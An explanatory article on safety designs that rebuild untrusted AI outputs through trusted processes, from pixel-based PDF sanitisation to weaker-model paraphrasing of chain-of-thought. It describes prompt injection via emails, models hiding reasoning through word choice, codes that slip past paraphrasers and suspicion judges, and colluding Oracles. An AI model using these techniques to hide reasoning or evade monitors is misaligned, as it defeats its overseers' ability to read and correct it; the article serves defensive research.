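# Rebuilding AI Model Outputs Through Trusted Processes

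## What it means to rebuild an output instead of using it

In safety designs that rebuild an AI model's output, a separate process that the designers trust produces a new version of it. Only the new version reaches the people who read it, the models that learn from it or the computers that run it. The trusted process can be a second AI model, an ordinary program such as a compiler, or a check against a list of permissions. One such design turns a PDF file into pictures of its pages and makes a clean file from the pictures. Another lets an AI assistant send an email only if a stored permission covers the recipient.

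The model at the start of the process is untrusted, meaning only that its output may be harmful. Training may have given it aims its makers did not intend, an attacker may have planted text in something it read, or it may have made a mistake. Rebuilding is appealing largely because it does not require finding out which of these happened.

### The general scheme

Someone sets a task T. The untrusted model produces an output x. A channel passes on some information about x, written c(x), and drops everything else. The trusted process, called the rebuilder and written R, then computes a result from the task and that information alone:

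y = R(T, c(x))

Only y has any effect.

Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to read a long email thread and choose one of eight free slots for a meeting. The model can write anything in its reply, but the channel passes on only a single number from 1 to 8. An ordinary program looks up the corresponding slot and writes the invitation, using names and wording the manager supplied. If the model's reply contains a link to a malicious website, the link cannot appear in the invitation, because the program never receives it.

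Designs differ mostly in how much c(x) contains. At the narrow end, it is a typed value, such as a number or one item from a fixed list. At the wide end, it is the entire text, which the rebuilder has to change, as when a second model paraphrases the first one's reasoning. *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (2026) describes a design in between, for systems software that an AI model repeatedly writes from scratch. The generated program may only propose effects. A fixed, handwritten mediator controls every operation that sends data out of the machine, and it performs one only after checking that the specification would have produced the same effect.

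### How much a channel can carry

A channel with k possible values carries at most log₂(k) bits. A choice among eight meeting times carries log₂(8) = 3 bits.

If the task is fixed and the rebuilder is an ordinary program with no randomness, k possible values of c(x) lead to at most k different results. However clever the untrusted model is, it can only pick one result from a list that the designers could have written out beforehand. By contrast, a hundred characters of lower-case letters and spaces allow 27¹⁰⁰ different messages (about 475 bits), too many for anyone to inspect.

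Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, proves the corresponding result for how much an observer learns about a program's secret input from its public output. An output with k possible values carries the most information on average when all k are equally likely, and that maximum is log₂(k) bits. Smith also measures the leak by the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try. If every value of the secret is equally likely at first, seeing one of k possible outputs multiplies that chance by k. With six voters choosing at random between two candidates, the chance of guessing every vote is 1 in 64. The tally can take seven values, so announcing it raises the chance to 7 in 64. Likewise, if an untrusted model leaks information about a random password through the meeting invitation, a thief's chance of guessing the password in one try is multiplied by at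 most eight.

The number k must count every possible value, not just the usual ones. Smith describes a program that prints a secret number in full when it is divisible by eight and otherwise prints 1. For a 64-bit number, the average leak is only about 8 bits, yet one time in eight the observer learns the whole number. By Smith's measure, which is based on the probability of guessing the secret correctly, the leak is about 61 bits. For the same reason, a channel that can carry free text in unusual cases counts as a free-text channel, even if it nearly always carries "yes" or "no".

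The information revealed by repeated answers adds up, at a rate that depends on the questions. Smith compares two ways of finding a secret from one-bit, yes-or-no answers. Twenty wrong guesses at a password rule out only twenty possibilities, while twenty well-chosen questions of the form "is it larger than this?" can identify one secret among about a million. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, raise the same worry about a "low-bandwidth Oracle", a powerful AI system that may only choose its answers from a fixed list. Suppose its overseers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers (10 bits). They could ask one Oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each half would come from a safe list, but the overseers would not have checked the combinations, and the two Oracles could cooperate to pick a dangerous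 one. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow the split only if the overseers can verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

The bound also requires that information leave only through c(x). In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) note that their guarantees do not cover the timing of an agent's actions or the length of its network packets, and that an observer can infer a limited amount from which tools the agent calls and in what order. If the assistant takes longer to choose some slots than others, the delay is also a channel, and the bound does not include its possible values.

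### Four kinds of harm

Capacity measures how much gets through, but whether it does damage depends on what it is. Four threats recur across these designs: executable code, instructions aimed at another model, hidden messages, and well-formed content that is false or harmful.

Executable code includes scripts and programs inside an output, and also data that makes the receiving software misbehave. *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, a paper by Bratus from the US defence research agency DARPA, describes a typical case. A message declares one length for an object and a larger one for something inside it. The receiving program reserves memory according to the smaller length, fills it according to the larger, and overwrites the memory next to it. Rebuilding works well against executable code when the channel carries a plain number or a picture. It is much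 harder when the task is to write software, because the result has to be executable.

Instructions aimed at another model can be used for prompt injection, in which a model obeys text placed in the data it reads. Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive the user's request and the documents they are to work on as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between the two. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails comes from an attacker and tells the assistant to forward private mail to an outside address. If the rebuilder is itself a language model, injection can happen twice, because a hijacked model may write an output that hijacks the rebuilder. Costa and colleagues therefore rank types of output by capacity. A true-or-false answer limits the attacker's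 influence to one bit, a fixed list allows somewhat more, and free text has no limit.

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside content that looks ordinary. Unlike encryption, which makes a message unreadable, it hides the fact that there is a message. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) describes a steganographic system as three procedures, which create a key shared by sender and receiver, embed the secret in innocent-looking content, and extract it. In AI models, the concern is largely about the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Each step becomes input for the next, so the model can work through a problem too long to solve in one step, and developers read the text to find out how the model reached its answer. A model that encoded information in its choice of words could reason in ways that developers would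 not notice when reading it.

An answer, such as the wrong meeting time, can fit the channel, contain no code and hide nothing, and still be bad. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an Oracle restricted to naming a company whose shares will rise may make them rise by naming it. In their toy simulation, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned without a forecast, plus 60% of the published forecast. A company on course to earn 6 therefore earned 7.8 when the Oracle predicted 6. Narrowing the channel limits how many bad answers are possible, but it cannot make any of them true. A rebuilder can help only if it has some independent knowledge of the facts.

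### What has to be trusted

The trusted computing base of a system is the set of parts that must work correctly for its security guarantee to hold. In the general scheme, it contains the rebuilder, the component that computes c(x), the machine they run on, and the barrier that keeps x from reaching anyone by another path. The component that computes c(x) is included because it handles the raw output and can be compromised by it.

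The list of trusted components tends to grow when someone writes it out in full. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes a setup in which an AI coding agent works on a research program without seeing certain files. The compiler may read those files, and the agent receives only the output of an ordinary build. For this to work, the designers have to trust the operating system's kernel, the software that isolates the agent's workspace, the vendor's program that runs the model, the model service behind it, the compiler and any policy checks they install themselves. They also have to trust the build files, because an agent that can edit a build recipe can make it print a protected file.

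*Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* argues for its mediator on the grounds that it stands between the generated code and any irreversible effect, whatever the code turns out to be. It does not claim that the mediator has a smaller trusted base than the obvious alternative, which is to prove the code correct. That alternative requires a checkable proof for every new version, a complete and accurate model of the machine, trustworthy tools from proof to finished program, and some assurance that the program running is the one somebody proved correct. If any of these fails, nothing signals the failure.

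### Rebuilding, filtering and monitoring

Filters and monitors are more familiar defences that also sit between a model and the world. A filter removes the parts of x that look bad, while a monitor lets x through and raises an alarm if it detects a problem. Rebuilding removes everything the channel does not carry, including problems that a filter or monitor would fail to recognise and leave in the output.

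Security agencies made this distinction for ordinary files. The information security manual from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB (2025), requires government bodies to convert data that crosses between security domains. It describes sanitisation, which removes active content and leaves the rest as intact as possible, as less secure than conversion. Bratus calls input sanitisation a practice to avoid in high-assurance systems. Attackers get round it, and sometimes they use the clean-up step itself to turn a harmless input into a harmful one. Sanitisation has this weakness because a filter looks for a few bad bytes, while whether an input is valid usually depends on the whole message.

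Costa and colleagues similarly complain that, for AI agents, filters and training models to resist prompt injection work only with some probability and give no firm assurance. Developers often have a human approve each action, but people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them.

The line between rebuilding and filtering is not always sharp. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys designs that track where each value came from and check it just before a tool call (a request by the model to run an outside program). If the check allows the call, the model's chosen values pass through unchanged, which is much like filtering. These designs still belong with the PDF redrawn from pictures because they block any action that no rule permits.

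### The prisoners' problem and the active warden

The idea of defeating a hidden message by changing its carrier is older than language models. In 1983 Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but all their messages pass through the warden, who delivers only those that he can read and that look innocent. The prisoners must therefore hide the plan inside innocent-looking messages.

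Anderson and Petitcolas explain in *On The Limits of Steganography* (1998) that the story was a ruse to interest academics in a classified problem. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors were to report the number of missiles without revealing their locations, and each side had to consider what else the other's equipment might secretly send out.

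Simmons's prisoners add a code to each message to prove that it is genuine, since they expect the warden to forge some. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* shows that they can give up part of this authentication code and use those bits for a secret, without changing the open message. With a 20-bit code, they could use 10 bits for the escape plan and keep 10 as protection against forgery. The warden cannot find the plan by reading the open message, because the plan is hidden in the authentication code.

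That warden is passive toward hidden messages. He looks for them and punishes what he detects. Later work added the active warden, who alters every message to destroy anything hidden in it, whether or not he suspects something. Postal censors had long done the same. Anderson and Petitcolas repeat the story of one who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased". The change kept the meaning but destroyed the code, so the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?"

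How well this works in general is less clear than the anecdote suggests. Anderson and Petitcolas consider a warden who can change only one position in every hundred without spoiling the message. If the sender spreads each hidden bit over a hundred positions chosen by a secret key, about 37% of the bits still get through untouched, and error correction can recover the rest. By contrast, *A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) finds that without a secret key, the number of errors needed to wreck the hidden channel grows no faster than the square root of the message's length, so spreading the secret over a longer text makes it more fragile. It is not obvious which result applies to an AI model that leaves messages for a copy of itself, because the two copies never agreed on a key but share everything else.

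### How much the rebuilder has to understand

Anderson and Petitcolas also state when an active warden can block hidden messages completely. His model of the communication must be as good as the prisoners', and the meaning must be fully separable from the choice of how to express it. If a sentence has 1,024 equally natural wordings, the choice among them can carry 10 hidden bits. A warden who knows all 1,024 and always substitutes the same one reduces that to zero, but one who knows only half of them leaves some room for hidden information.

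A rebuilder that understands the task as well as the untrusted model does could do the task alone, so the designers could close the channel (k = 1, zero bits) and switch the untrusted model off. A weak rebuilder cannot tell which features of x matter, so it copies them to be safe, and y ends up close to x. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a short story that hides a secret in the towns it mentions and the order in which they appear. Most copyists would preserve the secret even if they rephrased every sentence, because removing it means rewriting the plot.

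Some tasks fall between these extremes because choosing an answer is much harder than acting on it. Picking the best of 500 companies takes great skill, but naming it takes only about 9 bits, and placing the order takes no skill. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking an Oracle which research project on a list is most likely to succeed. The overseers would fund that project and another drawn at random, then reward the Oracle according to how much better its choice did. They would need to be able to compare the two results afterwards, but not to pick the winner themselves.

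The other favourable case is a format with exact rules. In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) built a warden for network traffic around what they call minimal requisite fidelity, which means keeping as much of the signal as its users need and destroying the rest. Internet protocols define what each field means, so the warden can rewrite whatever the rules leave open, and Fisk and colleagues report high assurance that it eliminates certain hidden channels completely. Images have no such rules, so the warden can only add noise up to the point where people would notice.

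## PDF files rebuilt from pixels

In a 2013 post on the blog The Invisible Things, Joanna Rutkowska, the security researcher who founded the operating system Qubes OS, described a tool that turns a suspicious PDF into a harmless one. The untrusted party is whoever wrote the file, and the tool protects the person who has to open it. Although the post does not involve AI, the tool fits the general scheme. The file is x, pictures of its pages are c(x), and a small program that builds a new PDF from the pictures is the rebuilder.

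Micah Lee, a journalist and security engineer, later wrote Dangerzone, which brings the same method to Windows, macOS and other versions of Linux. Lee's *About Dangerzone* explains how a document can harm its reader. It can load an image from a remote server, which tells the server's owner when someone opened the document and from which IP address. It can also run scripts when opened, or exploit a bug in the program that displays it. In 2016 Russian military intelligence sent American election workers 122 emails with a Word document that would have opened a back door on a vulnerable computer. Journalists cannot follow the usual advice to avoid opening attachments, because their sources send them documents.

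### From file to picture to file

Qubes runs programs in separate virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine. To convert a PDF, it starts a "disposable" virtual machine that holds none of the user's data and copies the file into it. Ordinary programs there open the file and draw each page as a grid of pixels. They write each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue. The disposable machine sends out only these numbers and the width and height of each page. The user's own virtual machine checks that the amount of pixel data exactly matches the width and height, then builds a new PDF from it.

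Dangerzone takes the same steps with a sandbox, an isolated environment that has no network connection and cannot access the user's files. It also accepts office documents, e-books and images. The office suite LibreOffice or the PDF library PyMuPDF first converts these to PDF inside the sandbox. The sandbox outputs the number of pages and the colour values, then shuts down. PyMuPDF then builds the new file outside the sandbox. Dangerzone's *Commit graph*, a log of changes to the program up to mid-2024, lists a resolution of 150 pixels per inch and a limit of 10,000 pages. The code outside the sandbox enforces the limit because an attacker who hijacked the sandbox could bypass a limit enforced inside it.

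### Why the sandbox must not return a PDF

A sandbox stops a hijacked program from reaching the rest of the computer, but the user still wants the document back. If the sandbox returned a finished PDF, a malicious file that had taken over the sandbox could return itself labeled "clean", which would defeat the purpose of the isolation. This is easy to miss. In *How Qubes makes handling PDFs way safer*, Lee first wrote that Qubes copies the trusted PDF back from the disposable machine, and the Qubes developer Marek Marczykowski-Górecki corrected him.

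Colour values avoid the problem because any list of bytes of the right length is a valid picture. The builder will treat anything a hijacked sandbox sends as colours, so nobody has to work out whether the sandbox was compromised. Rutkowska says that, at worst, the page looks like an untuned analogue television.

The builder must treat the bytes only as colours. Rutkowska used ImageMagick, an image program that tries to detect a file's format from its contents. If the bytes had looked like a PDF, ImageMagick would have opened them as a PDF outside the sandbox, and the attack would have succeeded. She therefore had to tell it explicitly to read the bytes as raw colour values.

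The worst a hijacked sandbox can do to the computer is produce a page of static, but it could do more harm to the reader by drawing a convincing invoice with a different account number. This gives the attacker little new power, since whoever wrote the file could have typed the false number in the first place. It would matter more if one sandbox handled many people's files. When a reader of the post suggested a central server that cleans PDFs as they arrive, Rutkowska objected that a single malicious file could take over the server, steal every later document and infect the people who received them.

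### What the reader gives up

Each page of the new PDF is an image, so the reader cannot search it, copy text from it or fill in a form. The file is also larger. The document Lee converted in Qubes grew from 624 kB to 2.3 MB. Rutkowska would not have used the converter on Intel's processor manual. She kept the original, along with other public documents, in a separate virtual machine that she could restore from a backup if one of the files compromised it. But most of the invoices and contracts she received by email were only a page or a few pages long, and she hardly noticed the loss with those.

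Dangerzone recovers part of what is lost. It compresses the new file and can run optical character recognition (OCR), which identifies the letters in a picture and adds a layer of searchable text. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone 0.11.0 released* (2026) reports that running OCR in parallel made it up to six times faster in internal tests. The Eclectic Light Company's *How to open a suspicious document or app* found the output good in a brief trial, but OCR worked poorly on grey text and the program did not handle very long single pages well. The program takes up 2.2 GB. Spreadsheet formulas and Word macros are permanently lost, as they would be in a printout, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone for Journalists*.

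### Tools that keep the approved parts

A picture of a spreadsheet is of little use to an accountant who needs the formulas. Content disarm and reconstruction tools take a file apart and rebuild it in a document format, leaving out unapproved content. The result can stay searchable and editable. *Content Rebuild*, an entry in MITRE D3FEND's catalogue of security techniques, defines the method as rebuilding a file according to its format's specification, which removes any component that nothing else in the file refers to. The entry cites only a patent from the company OPSWAT and gives no test results, so it does not show how well these tools work.

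Rutkowska considered this better than searching a file for dangerous parts and deleting them, which she called useless against a skilled attacker. But both methods have to parse the original file, or work out its structure, and most of the danger lies in that step. Parsers have bugs like any other code, and they handle complex data that an attacker may have designed to trigger those bugs. A malicious file can therefore take over the tool before the tool removes anything. When one reader replied that the real remedy was a parser written in safe code, Rutkowska answered that the absolute safety of so-called safe languages is a myth.

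Her objection is decisive against a tool that parses the file on the user's own machine, or that parses it in a sandbox and returns a finished document. It is weaker against a tool that divides the work as her converter does. She sketched such a tool herself, in which the disposable machine would take the PDF apart and send out only its simplest pieces, and the trusted side would assemble them into an almost fully working PDF.

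But the trusted side must then check every piece, and each kind of piece needs more code that may itself have bugs. Lines of text with a position on the page would need little checking, while spreadsheet formulas would need far more because a formula is a small program. Rutkowska called the choice a trade-off between security and features, and left the richer design as an exercise for the reader.

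### A simple format can carry a large message

At 150 pixels per inch, an A4 page is 1,240 pixels wide and 1,754 high. Each pixel takes three bytes, so the page comes to

1,240 × 1,754 × 3 = 6,524,880 bytes,

or about 52 million bits. The meeting invitation in the previous section carried three bits.

Most combinations of those bits would look like static, but a sender can still hide a lot of data in a page that looks normal. Flipping the lowest bit of a colour value changes it by one step on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for anyone to see. By using the lowest bit of each of the 6,524,880 values, a sender can hide 815,610 bytes in a page, enough for more than 100,000 words of English.

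Simplicity and low capacity are therefore different properties. A simple format leaves little room for error in the program that reads it, which keeps out executable code. A low-capacity format allows few possible values, which limits hidden messages. A number from 1 to 8 is both simple and low-capacity, while a raw bitmap is only simple.

A document's author does not fully control the lowest bits, because the sandbox redraws embedded pictures at its own resolution, which disturbs their finest detail. But a file that has hijacked the sandbox can choose the colour values itself. The changelog up to mid-2024 describes lossless compression, so a message in the lowest bits should reach the new PDF intact. Lossy compression, such as JPEG, would destroy much of the message, but a sender could respond by spreading a shorter one over many pixels, as did the senders who defeated Anderson and Petitcolas's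 warden.

The developers know that the pictures can carry data out of the sandbox. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Pwning Santa before the bad guys do* (2025) announced prizes for anyone whose document could steal secret strings planted inside and outside the sandbox. One accepted proof of theft was making the string appear in the converted document.

No program outside the sandbox runs colour values as commands, so a hidden message does harm only when someone knows to look for it, for example in a leaked document that a newspaper publishes. Freedom of the Press Foundation warns journalists that although Dangerzone removes metadata, such as the location stored in a photograph, it leaves steganography in place. Dangerzone also leaves printer tracking dots, the faint patterns that some colour printers add to a page and that can help identify a source.

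The copy must also keep the visible text to be useful, and OCR makes that text machine-readable again. Any false statement in the original therefore remains in the copy, as does any sentence that an AI assistant would obey as an instruction.

### What still has to be trusted

Rebuilding a PDF from pixels gives no protection if the file breaks out of the sandbox. Qubes relies on Xen to keep its virtual machines apart. Qubes OS issued seven security bulletins between March and July 2026, and the latest covered four Xen issues. A flaw in Xen does not necessarily let a file escape its virtual machine, but one that did would defeat the converter's protection.

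Dangerzone originally used Linux containers, which isolate a program but let it send requests directly to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A file that took over LibreOffice might then have needed only one kernel bug to reach the user's data. *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot, 2024) explains that since version 0.7.0, a Google program called gVisor has sat between the isolated program and the kernel. gVisor handles most requests itself and passes only a few kinds on to the kernel. It is written in Go, a language that prevents many common memory errors.

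In spring 2026 the developers tested gVisor against a newly disclosed kernel flaw that gave any ordinary user full control of Linux systems dating back to 2017. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *April is the cruelest month* (2026) reports that the attack failed because gVisor does not implement the vulnerable feature. This was only one exploit, and the developers were testing their own defence, but they had added gVisor to protect against this kind of flaw.

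In 2025, the developers offered $300 for retrieving a secret from the innermost sandbox, $1,000 for one from the container around it and $1,700 for one from the user's machine. They expected someone to win the $300 prize. They also admitted that nobody would use up a six-figure exploit on prizes this small, so an unclaimed top prize would prove little.

Independent evidence comes mainly from Include Security's *Security Assessment of Dangerzone’s Web and Client Applications* (2024), a 12-day audit in December 2023. The testers gave themselves a command line inside the containers, as if a malicious file had already taken over, and tried to escape. They judged the isolation robust and reported ten findings, three low-risk and seven informational. The audit came before Dangerzone adopted gVisor and before another change that matters more for the rebuilder.

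At the time of the audit, Dangerzone on Windows, macOS and most Linux systems built the new PDF in a second container. Version 0.8.0 moved that step onto the user's machine, mainly to avoid problems with permissions and disk space. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone 0.8.0 is out* (2024) describes the result as no less safe. The sandbox still sends out only pixels, but the auditors had raised the possibility that a page could be drawn to exploit a bug in the OCR software. They thought this unlikely and did not have time to build a working example. If such a bug exists, an attacker could now exploit it outside any sandbox, without defeating gVisor. Lee's list of the exploits an attacker would have to combine does not include this route. Users can avoid this risk by leaving OCR off, but then they cannot search the document.

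Data other than pixels has also left the sandbox. OSV's *CVE-2023-39342* (2023) describes a flaw in Dangerzone's command-line version, which printed the sandbox's log messages on the user's screen. A hijacked sandbox could put control characters in those messages to fake other messages or change the window's title. The developers fixed this in version 0.4.2. In early 2024 they also changed the program to work out its progress from the number of pages received instead of reading progress reports from the sandbox.

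Users must also trust the sandbox software their machines download, which includes gVisor. The developers rebuild each version from its published source code, check that the copies match bit for bit, and sign the version with a physical key (Freedom of the Press Foundation, 2026).

The original file remains on the computer after the conversion, and a file manager that draws thumbnails may open it automatically. Rutkowska's converter hides the original so that nobody clicks on it by mistake, and she advised users to turn thumbnails off. Lee notes that turning them off can be hard because previews are built so deeply into operating systems, and recommends installing updates promptly instead.

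## A model's written reasoning, paraphrased by a weaker model

A chain of thought is harder to rebuild than a PDF because the model that wrote it must keep using it. Reducing the reasoning to a number from 1 to 8 would leave the model almost nothing to continue from. The rebuilder therefore has to read the whole text and return text with the same meaning.

The worry is that a model's wording could carry information besides its meaning. "The result is therefore 12" and "so we get 12" mean the same thing, but a model could use the first when the answer to some other question is yes and the second when it is no, then recover that answer later by rereading the sentence. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) calls this encoded reasoning.

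*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) explains why training might lead a model to encode reasoning steps in its choice of words. Developers usually reward correct answers, but they may also penalise some of the steps that lead there, because the steps make the text too long or because raters disapprove of them. A model that encoded those steps would keep the reward and avoid the penalty. Human writing contains almost no examples of such encoding, but in reinforcement learning a model tries things out and repeats whatever earns a reward, so it can learn behaviour that is rare in human text. It would still have to encode steps by chance before training could reinforce the behaviour.

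A model could do much more reasoning in secret if it hid intermediate results in its text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes each one in a fixed number of layers. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the model has layers, the model must write intermediate results into the text, where a monitor can read them. But a model with 100 layers that hid these results across 1,000 tokens could in principle carry out 100,000 successive steps without stating any of them openly.

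A paraphraser could stop an untrusted model from passing itself hidden messages through its choice of words. After every few sentences, a weaker model that the developers trust rewrites the untrusted model's text, and the untrusted model continues from the new version. A number such as 12 survives because it is part of the meaning, but the paraphraser now determines whether the text uses "therefore" or "so". The paraphraser has the role of the active warden in Simmons's prisoners' problem, except that here one model is both sender and recipient.

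### Hiding one step in an opening sentence

Roger and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, first checked that a model could benefit from encoded reasoning. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo political questions with a short biography of the user, and trained it to give the answer the user would agree with. The biography revealed the user's politics only indirectly. For example, it might describe a user born in 1950 who disliked the president elected when they were 22. The model had to work out that the election was in 1972, recall that a conservative won it, and conclude that the user was probably liberal.

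When trained to answer immediately, models agreed with the user 54% of the time. Other models learned to begin with one of 18 bland sentences, each a code for an election year. For 1972, the model said it would "deliberate over the matter at hand". These models agreed with the user 80% of the time, although their answers never mentioned an election. When Roger and Greenblatt trained a model to pick its opening sentence at random, the advantage disappeared, so it came from the code rather than the extra words.

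This is weak evidence that a model would develop a code by itself. Roger and Greenblatt invented the code and taught it with 2,000 examples, and the model still did not learn to use it accurately in two of six training runs. The code also held only one intermediate result, or log₂(18) ≈ 4.2 bits.

### Measuring what gets past the paraphraser

Since the models of 2023 were poor at encoding, Roger and Greenblatt built stronger codes themselves, using programs that could call on a language model as often as needed. If even these codes get only a few bits past a paraphraser, a model with less skill should do no better. Each trial had four stages:

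1. An encoder receives a question and a random message of n bits, and writes an answer with the message hidden in it.
2. A paraphraser rewrites the answer, trying to keep the meaning and lose the message.
3. A decoder, which knows the code, tries to recover the message from the rewritten answer.
4. A judge scores the answer before and after the rewriting.

The fourth stage constrains both the encoder and the paraphraser. Training would select against an encoder that made its own answers worse, and nobody would use a paraphraser that made them worse.

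GPT-4 was the encoder in most of the experiments, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was the paraphraser. The questions were 256 varied instructions from AlpacaEval and 254 algebra word problems from AQUA-RAT. Some codes shifted the probabilities of individual words, while others put the message in an opening phrase, a stated age or an invented acronym.

Let f be the fraction of answers from which the decoder recovers the entire message. Roger and Greenblatt treat the channel as all or nothing: either the message arrives intact, or the decoder ends up with one of the other 2ⁿ − 1 messages at random. The capacity is then

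C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

The first term is the length of the message. The other two are the uncertainty that remains after decoding. With n = 6 there are 64 possible messages, and if the decoder recovers half of them,

C = 6 − 0.5 × log₂(2) − 0.5 × log₂(63/0.5) ≈ 6 − 0.5 − 3.49 ≈ 2.0 bits.

This is less than half of six bits because nothing indicates which of the decoder's results are right. If the decoder recovers the message a tenth of the time, the capacity falls to about 0.15 bits. The capacity is zero if the decoder recovers the message one time in 64, the rate expected from guessing.

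The formula treats a nearly correct message the same as a completely wrong one, so it underestimates the true capacity, as Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge. Suppose the decoder always gets exactly one of the six bits wrong and cannot tell which. Then f = 0 and the formula gives about 0.02 bits. But the decoder has narrowed 64 possible messages down to six, which conveys log₂(64/6) ≈ 3.4 bits. Roger and Greenblatt tried two other ways of estimating capacity, and their results changed little.

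### Two bits per answer

Before paraphrasing, some of the codes carried several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. Afterwards, almost all carried less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text, and only the codes that damaged the answers most carried more than 1 bit. For comparison, Roger and Greenblatt estimate that the AlpacaEval answers written by Llama 2, a small open model, each contained about 783 bits of unpredictability, counting both content and wording.

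Three bits per kilobyte is probably too little for hidden reasoning, because the model has to use its intermediate results soon after writing them, and a paraphraser that rewrites the text every few sentences leaves it only a fraction of a bit each time. But a message to another copy of the model can build up slowly. At that rate, a 100-kilobyte chain of thought, roughly 17,000 words, could carry 300 bits, more than twice the length of a 128-bit encryption key.

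The average also doesn't show how the bits arrive. A 6-bit message that gets through half the time has a capacity of 2.0 bits, and so does a 30-bit message that gets through whole in 8% of answers. If one success is enough to do harm, the 30-bit message is much worse. Smith's program that occasionally prints its whole secret has the same problem.

Roger and Greenblatt give an example of such a success. An AI model wrote a children's story set in a town called NNOLMH, whose six letters were the message. The paraphraser rewrote every sentence but kept the name, since a story's setting is part of its content. Anderson and Petitcolas had expected most copyists to miss a secret hidden in the towns of a short story.

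Roger and Greenblatt therefore added a second judge, which penalised suspicious-looking answers. It caught the crude uses of invented names. But an encoder that first checked its answers with the same judge, and substituted an innocent answer whenever its own was likely to fail, still got an average of 2 bits past the paraphraser without a penalty.

They also explain why the defender is at a disadvantage here. Suppose the decoder and the paraphraser each independently detect an n-bit hidden message with probability q. The message gets through when the decoder detects it and the paraphraser does not, so the capacity is roughly nq(1 − q) bits per answer. If both detect nine out of ten 30-bit messages, the capacity is still about 30 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 2.7 bits.

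### What the rewriting costs

On AlpacaEval, paraphrasing reduced the quality of the answers by 8%, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred them to a reference answer. On AQUA-RAT, the loss was very small compared with the difference in quality between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. But the AQUA-RAT judge scored how good the reasoning looked and ignored whether the final answer was correct, because any paraphraser can copy a final answer.

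Paraphrasing can also change the reasoning by accident. In one printed example, the original multiplies 1/52 by 1/4 and gets 1/20. The paraphrase gives 1/208, which is the right product, although the method is still wrong. A monitor who read only the paraphrase would miss the model's multiplication error.

The algebra problems provide some evidence on the dilemma from the first section, that a rebuilder that understands the task well enough could do it alone. Roger and Greenblatt showed GPT-3.5 the question and told it to keep only the parts of GPT-4's reasoning that were relevant to answering it. The paraphrases kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5's own answers. They also scored higher than new reasoning that GPT-3.5 wrote with GPT-4's final answer as a hint. This suggests that GPT-3.5 could restate an argument it could not have produced, as the design requires.

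Paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 added about 5% to the cost of running GPT-4 at October 2023 prices. It also added about 50% to the waiting time, because GPT-3.5 was only twice as fast as GPT-4 and had to rewrite all of the text.

All of these figures come from paraphrasing finished answers. Roger and Greenblatt did not interrupt a model mid-reasoning and make it continue from words it had not written, so they did not measure how much that would disturb it.

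### What a weaker model cannot rewrite

Developers trust the paraphraser because it is weak. A model as capable as the untrusted one might recognise a code hidden in the reasoning and preserve it, or use the same code itself. But a weaker model will sometimes be unable to paraphrase the reasoning, and Roger and Greenblatt expect this to happen in two ways.

The paraphraser may understand the text but be unable to replace parts of it. For example, if the untrusted model supplies a large prime number for use in cryptography, the paraphraser may recognise that the choice of prime could encode a message, but it cannot find another prime of that size. A milder version of this problem occurs when the text illustrates an abstract idea with an example, because a weak model may not be able to think of a different one that works as well.

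In other cases the paraphraser understands the text too poorly to tell which changes are safe. For example, the order in which a program calls two functions could encode a bit. Swapping the calls is harmless in some programs and breaks others. If the paraphraser cannot tell which kind of program it has, it must either keep the order, which preserves the bit, or swap the calls and risk breaking the program.

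Roger and Greenblatt suggest making the untrusted model avoid such choices. A judge could penalise it for using a prime that does not come from a common cryptographic library, or an example other than the standard one. Coding rules could leave fewer places where the order of calls is optional. This should work for routine tasks, but sometimes the stronger model is used because it can make an unusual choice.

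Even a skilled paraphraser keeps some features of the original because it is instructed to. Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that information carried by the pattern of a model's reasoning survives ordinary paraphrase better than information carried by the wording.

The 2023 experiment also excluded attacks on the paraphraser itself, such as text that causes it to copy a passage word for word. Roger and Greenblatt justify this by assuming that developers would train the paraphraser after fixing the untrusted model, so the defender moves last. That assumption is reasonable for a code learned in training, but less reassuring if the untrusted model has read an attacker's web page, since the attacker can write a new page after the developers finish training the paraphraser.

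They could not determine how far the result extends to stronger models. Their codes may have been better than anything a model could devise, because separate programs handled the encoding and decoding, with the details fixed in advance. But a very capable model might find regularities in language that no human designer would think of. If the best model that developers trust is much weaker than the best model in use, the paraphrases may lose too much to be useful.

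### Paraphrasing as a test

Developers can also use a paraphraser to test whether a model relies on the wording of its reasoning. They paraphrase a sample of the reasoning, rather than running the paraphraser every time the model runs, as they would for a defence. They then check whether the model's answers get worse, which they should if the wording held steps that the model needed.

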